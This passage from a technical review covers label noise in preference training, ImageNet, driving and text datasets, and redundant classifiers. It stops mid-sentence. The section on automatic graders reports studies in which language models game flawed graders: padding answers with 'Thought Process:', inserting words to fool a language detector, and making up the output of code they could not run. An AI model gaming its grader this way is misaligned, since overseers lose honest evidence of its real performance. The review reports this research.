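When a fifth of the preferences were flipped, standard DPO's score barely changed if the flips were random but fell 9 points if they depended on length. Dr. DPO lost 17 points to the length-dependent errors and ended up slightly worse than guessing. Cho and colleagues' own method did better than both, but it too scored lower with length-dependent flips (58.3%) than with random ones (64.9%). Standard DPO did worse with 10% length-dependent flips than with 20%, which suggests that individual figures vary considerably from run to run. Still, at every noise rate, all three methods lost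 more to the systematic errors than to the random ones.

The original labels add some uncertainty. If 39% of the test comparisons were labeled wrong at random, a perfect model would match only 61% of the labels, but all three methods matched more than that when no noise was added. Either the 39% estimate is too high or the models also reproduce some of the annotators' errors.

Noise-resistant methods showed a similar weakness in simulated robots. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the robots from comparisons between pairs of movements. When errors in the comparisons depended on features of the movements, a leading noise-resistant method deteriorated significantly in some settings, and a method with no protection against noise did better in most.

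*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the opposite result for one kind of systematic error. Its reward models learned from graded preferences, which record how much better one answer is than the other. A systematic shift of the grades hardly affected accuracy. Random labels did more harm. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models was 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, 76% when half were and 53% when all were. This is probably because a uniform shift changes how strongly the labels favour an answer but seldom which answer they favour, and the test checks only whether the model ranks the two answers in the right order.

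### Automatic graders in reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning with automatic graders. The model writes several answers to a question, the grader (a program or another model) accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. In supervised training, the dataset fixes how many examples have wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so if it finds a kind of answer that the grader wrongly accepts, it can produce more answers of that kind.

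Random grading errors shrink the learning signal. If the grader accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of correct ones, whatever the answers contain, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − a − b

This is the same factor as for noisy labels with two classes, and correct answers keep their advantage as long as it is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors and concludes that random ones mostly slow learning. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from about 5% to 72% even though the grader's verdicts were reversed for 40% of the questions. With correct verdicts, it reached 76%.

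That tolerance has limits. When Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts for 30% of questions, a Llama model collapsed, although J was still 0.4. In another study in the review, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, under a fixed training budget. The Qwen result may also understate the harm from random noise. A related Qwen model gained 21 points on the same problems from entirely random rewards, possibly because it had seen many of them in pretraining.

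Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, avoided familiar test questions by generating new sums of decimal numbers for every training step. They could check every answer exactly, and they deliberately added errors to the grader. With a correct grader, a Qwen model and an OLMo model improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

| Grader's error | Effect on true accuracy |
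|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections, at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common way of writing formulas | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects all correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right number | Stalls below the level reached with a correct grader |
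| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

Systematic rejections did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them. When the grader rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector.

Systematic acceptances were worse. The model trained with "Certainly" began its answers with the word and still mostly calculated correctly. Once nearly all its answers were accepted, the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and learning stalled. The model trained with "python" wrote code that it could not run and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and on whether answers with it were usually better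 or worse than the model's other answers. Behaviours that went with worse answers led to collapse if they were common at the start, but usually died out if they were rare.

The error rate at the start of training did not predict the damage. In the experiment where the grader accepted approximately correct numbers, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted errors by allowing only overestimates or only underestimates. The grader then made fewer mistakes at first, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model in one direction.

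Real graders have comparable weaknesses. In a study by Zhao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model served as the grader and tended to accept answers that opened like a line of reasoning. After another model was trained with this grader, 94% of that model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". However, the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

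A systematic error does less damage when the model can't exploit it. Zhu and Kang, also in the review, replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Each wrong reference rewards one specific mistake on one question, so the model probably has no general trick to learn. The damage was also smaller than the nominal error rate suggests, because about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

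## Label errors in ImageNet and other test sets

In most experiments on label noise, researchers corrupt correct labels themselves, so they know which ones are wrong. Auditors of an existing dataset have to find the wrong labels. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, and an expert needs about a minute to review each image properly. Auditors therefore often use a trained model to select which labels people should check. This saves a great deal of work, but the model then influences which errors they find.

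### Confident learning

Confident learning, a method that Northcutt and colleagues developed in 2019, estimates how many labels are wrong and which ones. It needs only the recorded labels and a model's probabilities for each example:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. A model tested on its own training data might only repeat labels it has memorised.
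2. For each class, take all the examples recorded under it and average the probability that the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and treat the most probable of these as the likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for every pair of recorded class and likely true class. Scale the counts so that they add up to the actual number of examples recorded under each class.
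5. Add up the counts in which the two classes differ. If they make up 5% of the dataset, flag the 5% of examples for which the model most strongly prefers another class to the recorded one.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". A photograph recorded as "fox" that the model rates 85% likely to be a dog counts as a mislabelled dog. One that it rates 70% dog and 30% fox doesn't count, because it reaches neither threshold, even though "dog" is the more probable class. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally overconfident about one class. If 100 of a dataset's 1,000 photographs are recorded as "fox", and 48 of these are counted as foxes and 12 as dogs, scaling those counts to total 100 gives 80 and 20, so an estimated 2% of the dataset is dogs labelled "fox".

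Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the errors exactly under three conditions. The noise must be class-conditional, a fox must be more likely than any other animal to be labeled "fox" (and likewise for every class), and the model's probabilities must not be too far from their ideal values.

An annotator who marks all poodles as cats violates the assumptions of confident learning. Splitting the data doesn't help, because every part contains the same error and the model's predictions match the wrong labels. Confident learning is therefore good at finding errors when most similar examples are labeled correctly, but poor at finding errors the model has learned to reproduce.

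### The audit of ten datasets

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item. They saw the recorded label and the model's alternative, along with examples of both classes, and chose one label, both or neither. The item counted as an error unless at least three workers chose only the recorded label.

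| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (images) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |
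| 20news (forum posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10 million | 533,249 | 732 of 1,000 checked | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound because the crowd workers didn't check any unflagged items.

However, the count of 2,916 errors in ImageNet uses a broad definition of error. A majority of workers chose the model's alternative label for only 1,428 of these images, or 2.9% of the validation set. For 597, they chose both labels, which makes the recorded label incomplete but not wrong. They rejected both labels for 293 and reached no majority for 598.

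Experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images to estimate how many errors the method had missed. They spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the validation set was unflagged, the missed errors add about 14 percentage points, raising the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%.

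More than half of the newly found errors were again in images that showed both classes. If we count only images whose recorded label the experts rejected, their figures give an error rate of about 9% for the whole validation set.

### The rank reversal

Northcutt and colleagues then tested 34 published networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. The networks that most often matched the wrong recorded labels tended to do badly on the corrected labels. PyTorch and Keras, in the table, are software libraries that distribute trained networks.

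| Network | Matches recorded label | Rank | Matches corrected label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn systematic patterns of label error that smaller ones lack the capacity to fit. Across the whole validation set, however, they found that correcting or removing the errors left the models' ranking essentially unchanged.

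Part of the reversal arises because a network has only one top prediction per image, which can't match both the wrong label and the corrected one. NASNet matched the wrong label on 19.6% of the images, so its corrected accuracy could be at most 80.4%, below the 82.4% that ResNet-18 reached. Top-5 accuracy leaves room for both labels, and Northcutt and colleagues report that the negative correlation then disappears. They suggest this is because training optimises the top prediction, but having room for both labels would have the same effect.

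NASNet may have matched the wrong labels three times as often as ResNet-18 partly because of how the researchers chose the images. They used a ResNet-50 to flag suspect labels and offered the workers its top class as the alternative. On these 1,428 images, that auditing network would therefore score 100% on the corrected labels and 0% on the recorded ones. Neither ResNet-50 in the ranking does so, so both must differ from it somewhat. If the auditing network had learned to reproduce a wrong label, it would have predicted the recorded label, and the image would not be in the set. The test can therefore reveal errors that NASNet learned but not those that the auditing network learned, and it favours any network whose predictions are similar to the auditing network's.

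Model size also does not explain the full ranking well. Seven architectures appear in both PyTorch and Keras versions, and for six of them the PyTorch version ranks higher on the corrected labels. For ResNet-50 the gap is 7 points, nearly as large as the gap between the PyTorch ResNet-50 and NASNet. Differences in training or image preparation must account for this. AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, a very small network, rank lowest.

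Some of the corrections are doubtful as well. Among the flagged images that both groups reviewed, the crowd workers preferred the model's alternative for 24.7% and the experts for only 17.7%. The experts therefore disagreed with at least 28% of the crowd's corrections. The reversal also appeared on CIFAR-10, but the comparison there used only 18 images. The small VGG-11 got 12 of them right and the larger VGG-19 got 7.

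Northcutt and colleagues suggest three possible causes without choosing between them: large networks fit errors in the training set, developers tuned them to errors in the validation set, or they are more sensitive to the change in labels. They do not mention that a ResNet-50 was used to select the images. That selection also affects their projection that ResNet-18 would outperform ResNet-50 if 9% of the test images were mislabelled instead of 2.9%, because the projection assumes that any further mislabelled images would resemble the 1,428. A fairer test needs images that were not selected because a single network disagreed with their labels, and it helps to know how the wrong labels arose.

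### Errors from ImageNet's labelling procedure

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace many of the errors to the way ImageNet's creators collected labels. For each class, the creators searched the internet for its name and synonyms. They then showed crowd workers a grid of the results and asked them to select every image that contained the class, regardless of what else the image showed. The workers did not know what the other classes were and could only accept or reject the search term as a label.

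Tsipras and colleagues repeated this task with 10,000 validation images, and also asked workers about other labels that ten networks had suggested. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the recorded one. They selected far fewer labels when they saw the options together and had to choose between them. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a non-expert who is shown a terrier and the name of one breed has little reason to reject that name.

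This procedure produces several kinds of error. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Both labels look acceptable to someone who doesn't know that ImageNet has a better class for each image. Many images also contain objects from several classes, and the search term determines which of them becomes the label. Some classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

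The same labeling procedure can produce both random and systematic errors. Tsipras and colleagues found that no network could distinguish some pairs of classes that confused the workers much better than chance. The search engines had probably returned the same kinds of picture for both names, so the labels were nearly random. Networks did well on other such pairs, probably because the search results for the two names differed consistently.

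Asking more non-experts does not fix the labels of animals that only specialists can identify. Beyer and colleagues therefore counted ImageNet's original label as an extra vote on animal images, because ImageNet's creators had drawn on expert websites. Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 expert annotators for *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a study of how ImageNet misrepresents biodiversity.

### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

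Two groups have relabelled the ImageNet validation set. Beyer and colleagues showed each of 24,889 images to five crowd workers, with up to eight candidate labels at a time. They kept the original label for the other images because six networks all agreed with it, so any label error that all six reproduced would remain.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all the images from scratch and draw a box around every object that a viewer would notice immediately. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images show more than one class, compared with 18.3% in a 2020 audit by Shankar and colleagues.

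| Audit | Who checked the labels | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues, main audit | Crowd workers, flagged images only | at least 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, expert review | Experts, 1,934 images | about 20%, or 9% without images that show both classes |
| Beyer and colleagues | Crowd workers, where networks or the original label disagreed | 15.7% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Trained annotators, all images | about 12% |

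*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) is the source of the figure for Beyer and colleagues. It compared the two relabelled sets and counted images with no accepted label as wrong. After excluding unclear cases, it puts the error rate under Volkov and colleagues' labels at 11.1%. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Given the two error rates, this means the original label is wrong under both sets for only about 6% of images. Much of the uncertainty is thus about what the correct label is, and neither set can be treated as fully correct.

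Other audits examine only the images that networks get wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every mistake that a few top networks still made on a version of the ImageNet test that accepts several labels per image. Nearly half of these supposed mistakes were correct, and 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

Guo shows that this kind of selection strongly concentrates label errors. Of the 50,000 validation images, there are 1,892 on which all 66 of the study's networks trained on ImageNet labels fail, and 61% of these have a wrong label. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single object for which no network names a class that is present, which is what a developer of a difficult test would want. ImageNet-Hard, a test made from images that an earlier network got wrong, lists no correct answer for 32% of its ImageNet images.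 Errors in these answer keys also make separately built networks appear to fail on the same images.

By Guo's figures, searching only the images for which all 66 networks predicted a different label from the recorded one misses about four-fifths of the mislabelled images. For each of those missed, at least one network predicted the incorrect recorded label.

### Do networks learn the errors?

A network could match a wrong label by making the same mistake independently, for instance because two kinds of snake look alike. To show that the network learned the mistake from the labels, researchers need cases where the image alone does not determine the answer.

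Beyer and colleagues found that, for images containing several classes, networks had learned which of the correct labels ImageNet was likely to have recorded. They calculated how accurate a classifier would be if it recognised every object but picked one of the valid labels at random. No network could reliably exceed this accuracy if the recorded label were an unbiased choice among the valid ones. For "desktop computer", where most images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the limit is about 30%, but two of the best networks reached 71% and the older VGG-16 reached 60%.

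When an ImageNet image contains several objects, the recorded label does not always name the main one. Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to choose the main object in 2,156 such images, and in 650 of them the majority chose something other than the recorded label. Networks still predicted the recorded label for these images much more often than they would have by choosing randomly among the objects. For example, some photographs are labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, although the military uniform is more prominent. A network can learn that uniforms often appear in images labelled "pickelhaube", while pickelhaubes seldom appear in images labelled "military uniform".

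Volkov and colleagues' labels make it possible to test models on images whose recorded labels are wrong, without using a ResNet-50 to select the images. The table gives accuracy on the new labels, separately for images where the old label agreed with them and images where it did not. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are language models that can also process images. EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 are image networks trained on ImageNet's labels.

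| Model | Old label agrees, one class | Old label disagrees, one class | Old label disagrees, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 46.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 78.9% | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 77.2% | 45.9% | 42.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93.8% | 36.7% | 28.7% |
| EVA-02 | 96.9% | 35.6% | 29.8% |

The image networks are 13 to 20 points more accurate than the language models where the old labels were right, and 9 to 15 points less accurate where those labels were wrong. One would expect this if networks trained on ImageNet had learned its errors.

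The published accuracies also put a lower bound on how often EVA-02 repeats wrong labels. Of the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, it matches the old label on 91.33%, or about 43,940. It answers correctly on about 42,570 images where the old label is right. Even if all of those answers match the old label, the remaining 1,370 or so matches must be with wrong labels. EVA-02 therefore reproduces at least 33% of the 4,150 wrong labels in this group, whereas random guessing among 1,000 classes would reproduce about 0.1%.

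Not all of these matches are learned errors. Some may be independent mistakes about similar classes. In others, the old label may be right, since Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not wildlife experts. The annotators also saw suggestions from other models, including multimodal language models in a later checking phase. These suggestions may have moved the new labels towards those models' answers.

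The test gives less support to the idea that larger networks learn more of the errors. Volkov and colleagues tested four supervised networks on single-class images. Their accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 96.9% on images whose old label was correct, and from 35.6% to 36.7% on images whose old label was wrong. Whether a model had trained on ImageNet's labels made a much larger difference.

### Missing boxes in driving scenes

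In driving datasets, annotators draw boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects, and a common error is to leave one out. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a well-known driving dataset, with new, high-quality ones and found that at least 18% were missing or inaccurate. The automatic methods it tested missed up to 66% of the errors.

Many of the objects missing from KITTI's labels are small, distant or only partly visible. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), researchers corrected 97 KITTI images by hand, removing 41 of the 566 original boxes and adding 430, of which 425 were around cars. Most of these cars were far away, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) likewise found that most of KITTI's label errors concern small objects. It included areas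 that KITTI's creators had marked as "don't care", so some of the omissions it counted may have been deliberate.

Missing boxes around distant cars are predictable from the image, so a network can learn to ignore distant cars. If the test labels also omit distant cars, detecting one counts as a false positive. Other omissions look more like oversights. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft, many of them in the labeling of clearly visible objects close to the vehicle.

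### Text and question answering

The labels in text datasets often come from a rule instead of an annotator. In the IMDB dataset, a film review counts as negative if its writer gave the film four or fewer points out of ten, and as positive if the writer gave it seven or more. A favorable review with a low score therefore gets a label that doesn't fit the text, even though nobody made a mistake. Northcutt and colleagues estimate an error rate of 2.9% for this dataset, but that figure is uncertain because the five workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 reviews counted as errors. They agreed on the opposite label for only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the dataset.

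Ambiguous answers are also a problem in tests of question-answering models. VQA v2, a set of questions about images, includes answers from ten people for each question. Guo calls a question's official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it, though that answer may still be correct. Disputed answers are more common among questions that more models fail, at rates within 1.6 points of those Guo predicted from the ImageNet results. The pattern did not hold in AdVQA, a set of questions collected because a model failed them. Guo expected more disputed answers there than in VQA v2 but found fewer.

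### How label errors distort test scores

Random and systematic errors in a test set have opposite effects on the comparison between a good model and one that has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the photographs in a test of cats and dogs show poodles. One classifier gets every photograph right. The other learned from the annotator who marks poodles as cats, and is otherwise perfect. Their measured accuracy depends on the test labels:

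| Test labels | Classifier that is always right | Classifier that outputs "cat" for poodles |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 95% |
| 5% flipped at random | 95% | 90.5% |
| All poodles marked as cats | 95% | 100% |

Random flips in the test labels again leave the better classifier ahead. A network that has memorised random errors in its training set doesn't gain from them either, because the test set has different ones. But a systematic error shared by the training and test labels lowers the score of a classifier that is right and raises the score of one that has learned the error. As with the feature-dependent errors on Fashion-MNIST, the developer would choose the worse classifier, and a larger test set labelled by the same annotator would only make that choice look more certain.

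ImageNet's creators used the same procedure for the training and validation labels, so a network that learns the errors in the training labels can score higher on the validation set by repeating them. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the old labels with new ones, the scores of the multimodal language models rose by 5 to 6 points, those of the supervised networks by at most 1.2, and EVA-02's by 0.05. On the images whose old label was wrong, EVA-02 gained credit for about 1,400 correct answers but lost it for at least 1,370 that had matched the errors. Its lead over GPT-5.4 fell from 18.8 points to 13.7.

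Some of this change comes from the new test accepting any of several valid classes, rather than from wrong labels. Images whose old label was wrong can account for at most 3.8 of the 5.1 points that GPT-5.4 gained.

Beyer and colleagues found a similar effect among image networks. In the less accurate half of the networks they tested, each additional point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on their new labels. In the more accurate half, it corresponded to only 0.51. The later networks were still better overall, but they had improved less on the new labels than on the original ones. A network that reproduced every original label would score 90.0% on the new labels. Noisy Student, one of the best networks at the time, scored 90.6% on the new labels, although it scored only 88.4% on the original ones.

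## Why systematic label errors make redundant models fail together

Two classifiers trained on data from an annotator who labeled poodles as cats both output "cat" for poodles, so neither can correct the other's error. How often any two redundant models fail together depends on how each model's failures are distributed across the inputs.

### Joint failure and covariance

Suppose that two channels, A and B, each have their own labelling run and their own training run. Let a(x) be the probability that A fails on input x, counted over all the labels and trained models that this process could have produced, and let b(x) be the same for B. Once the input is fixed, the two runs have nothing else in common, so both channels fail on x with probability a(x)·b(x). The overall rate of joint failure is the average of this product over the inputs that the system meets:

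P(both fail) = E[a(x)·b(x)]

Let ā and b̄ be the average failure rates of the two channels. The covariance of a and b is the average product of their deviations from these rates:

Cov(a, b) = E[(a(x) − ā)·(b(x) − b̄)] = E[a(x)·b(x)] − ā·b̄

Joint failure therefore equals

P(both fail) = ā·b̄ + Cov(a, b)

The probability that both models fail is the product of their failure rates, ā·b̄, plus the covariance, which is positive if A tends to fail on the same inputs as B.

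Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this result for conventional programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs fail on input x. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in later work on fault-finding techniques, call this kind of quantity a "difficulty function". If two programs are picked at random from the population, a and b both equal θ, and the covariance becomes the variance of θ. A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if θ is the same for practically all inputs, so even programs by teams that never spoke to each other fail independently only if practically all inputs are equally difficult.

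The same argument applies to trained models, with labelling and training runs in place of the programmers. A systematic label error makes some inputs far more "difficult" than others, because every run that follows the same labelling rule produces a model that fails on them.

If A and B come from different processes, the covariance can also be negative, which makes the pair more reliable than two channels that fail independently. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes negative covariance as unlikely, but identifies Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case for pairs from different processes. This is because the covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, a limit it reaches when a and b rise and fall together.

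Errors that follow a fixed rule can still be described with probabilities. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when the failures occur. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. Similarly, nobody knows when a classifier that mislabels poodles will next be given one.

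### A mislabelled region

Suppose that people pushing bicycles appear in 1% of a car's frames, and that the labelling instruction puts them under "no pedestrian". Two classifiers learn from separate labelling runs that both follow this instruction, and both miss these people every time. On all other frames, each classifier fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the other. Then

each fails: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 1.495%

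both fail: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.005² = 1.002%

Multiplying the two classifiers' failure rates would give a joint failure rate of 0.01495², or 0.022%. The actual rate is about 45 times higher, and nearly all of it (0.98 percentage points) comes from the covariance. The second classifier gets right all but one in 200 of the ordinary frames that the first gets wrong, but none of the frames of people pushing bicycles that the first gets wrong.

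This difference could decide whether a system passes a safety assessment. Littlewood and his co-authors give the example of the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the UK's nuclear inspectorate accepted one in 1,000. If the two classifiers failed independently, they would fail together about once in 4,500 frames and meet a limit of one in 1,000, but they actually fail together about once in 100.

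A third classifier with the same instruction and the same failure rates barely helps:

| Arrangement | System fails if | Actual failure rate | Rate if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | it is wrong | 1.495% | 1.495% |
| Two channels, one correct output is enough | both are wrong | 1.002% | 0.022% |
| Three channels, one correct output is enough | all three are wrong | 1.000% | 0.0003% |
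| Three channels, majority vote | at least two are wrong | 1.007% | 0.066% |

When one correct output is enough, adding a third channel to two prevents about one failure per 40,000 frames. Adding more channels cannot bring the failure rate below 1%, and neither can better training on the ordinary frames.

A comparator, which raises an alarm when two outputs differ, doesn't help with the mislabelled region either. Both classifiers output "no pedestrian" for a person pushing a bicycle, so the comparator raises no alarm. It raises an alarm on 0.99% of frames, all of them ordinary. If the failures were independent, it would detect 98.5% of the first classifier's failures, but here it detects a third.

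An engineer who uses the alarms to estimate reliability can also get the wrong answer. If two channels fail independently and disagree on 0.99% of frames, each must fail on about 0.5%. The engineer would conclude that they fail together on 0.0025% of frames, which is too low by a factor of 400. Testing the classifiers on labelled frames does not correct this estimate if the test labels follow the same instruction. Those labels give "no pedestrian" as the right answer for people pushing bicycles, so each classifier appears to fail on 0.5% of frames and both on 0.0025%, almost exactly as if they failed independently.

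With more than two classes, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree. If two classifiers with ten classes both fail by chance, and all wrong classes are equally likely, they choose the same wrong class only one time in nine. A comparator detects the failure in the other eight cases. When annotators mislabel examples according to a rule, the rule usually also determines which wrong class they choose, and both classifiers learn to predict that class.

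Eckhardt and Lee assume that the system has no safe state to fall back on, so they count simultaneous errors as a system failure whether the wrong outputs match or differ. If a car can slow down when its classifiers disagree, the dangerous failures are those in which the classifiers give the same wrong output, because the car can detect a disagreement even when neither output is right.

### When more channels make a vote worse

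For a majority vote among N channels, with N odd, the covariance is no longer enough. Eckhardt and Lee's formula needs the whole distribution of θ over the inputs:

P(majority fails) = E[ Σ_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N} C(N, j) · θ(x)^j · (1 − θ(x))^(N−j) ]

Statistical models that summarise the dependence between programs in a single correlation coefficient may be inaccurate, because the probability that programs give the same wrong output probably varies with the input.

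The formula implies that a vote helps on inputs where θ is below one half and does harm where θ is above it. Suppose that annotators put 60% of people pushing bicycles under "no pedestrian", and that each trained network misses 60% of such people in new frames, much as the network in the cat-label experiment reproduced the share of wrong labels. If each network has its own labelling run, the rates for these frames are:

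| Share that each network misses | 1 network | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | close to 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | close to 100% |

The channels therefore have the same tipping point as the idealised learner. A single network that memorises labels still gets 40% of these people right by accident, but a vote among many such networks removes these accidental successes. Eckhardt and Lee ask whether adding versions always lowers the failure rate or whether there is a best number. The answer depends on how common inputs with θ above one half are. If such mislabelled frames are rare, the vote can still lower the overall failure rate by removing failures on other inputs.

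### Do separate labelling runs repeat the same errors?

These examples assume that a second labelling run makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* by generating ten separate sets of wrong labels for the same data. They used graphs, which are datasets of linked items. One of these, Cora-ML, contains 2,995 scientific papers linked by citations and divided into seven subject classes.

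To imitate human annotators, Kim and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini classify items based on their text. On Cora-ML, it mislabeled 30.6% of the papers. Such errors often follow an understandable association. In another dataset, of history books, the model placed *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". For comparison, Kim and colleagues also flipped the same share of labels at random. They produced ten sets of labels of each kind and counted how often each paper was mislabeled.

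Under random flips, the counts formed a bell-shaped distribution, with no sign that any papers were more vulnerable than others. The language model's errors gave a skewed distribution because the model repeatedly mislabeled the same papers.

The joint-failure formula also applies to the labels themselves. Let r(x) be the probability that a labelling run gets paper x wrong. Two runs are both wrong about a paper with probability

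r̄² + Var(r)

where r̄ is the noise rate. For random flips at 30.6%, the variance is zero and two runs share errors on 9.4% of the papers. About 2.6% of papers would escape all ten runs, and only 0.2% would be wrong in eight or more. At the other extreme, if the runs always mislabelled the same papers, they would share errors on the full 30.6%. A skewed distribution of counts puts the language model somewhere between these limits.

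The repeated errors also lowered a trained network's accuracy more than random errors did. On the history books, each kind of noise made about 32% of the labels wrong. A graph network called GraphSAGE reached 83.2% accuracy with correct labels, 82.4% with random flips and 66.5% with the language model's errors. The gap was much smaller on Cora-ML, where accuracy was 73.6% with random flips and 70.3% with the language model's errors.

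All ten runs used the same language model, so the experiment is like asking one annotator to label everything ten times. Two annotators with different habits might share fewer errors. The counts also record only whether a label was wrong, not whether the runs chose the same wrong class. They probably did, because Kim and colleagues found that the language model's errors went mainly to a few plausible classes.

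Some of the repeated errors may not matter much for redundancy. Trained networks tended to be less certain about the papers that were mislabeled most often, which suggests that many of these papers are hard to classify. Two networks might both fail on some of them even if trained on correct labels. Kim and colleagues measured repeated label errors but did not measure how often networks trained on separate sets of labels fail together.

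### Random flips on shared labels

So far, each channel has had its own labelling run. If both channels use the same recorded labels, the labels are a second thing they have in common, besides the input. Let a(x, L) and b(x, L) be the failure probabilities on input x after training on a particular set of recorded labels L, and let a(x) and b(x) be their averages over all possible sets. The law of total covariance then gives

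P(both fail) = ā·b̄ + Cov(a(x), b(x)) + E[ Cov(a(x, L), b(x, L) | x) ]

The last term measures how much the random errors in one labelling run affect both channels. It is zero when the channels' labels are drawn independently. When the channels share labels, it can be large even if all inputs are equally difficult, so the channels can fail on the same inputs without the label errors following a systematic rule.

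A small example makes this clear. Suppose that there are two classes, that 20% of labels are random flips, and that each classifier decides by a majority vote among the three training examples most similar to the input, which all truly belong to its class. The vote goes wrong if at least two of the three labels are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If both classifiers use the same three examples with the same labels, their votes are identical, so they fail on the same 10.4% of inputs. If each has its own labelling run, they fail together on 0.104², or 1.1%, of inputs. Adding a third classifier lowers the rate at which all of them fail together to 0.1% if the labels are drawn independently, but leaves it at 10.4% if they are shared. A comparator would never raise an alarm with shared labels.

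Averaging over more examples shrinks the problem quickly:

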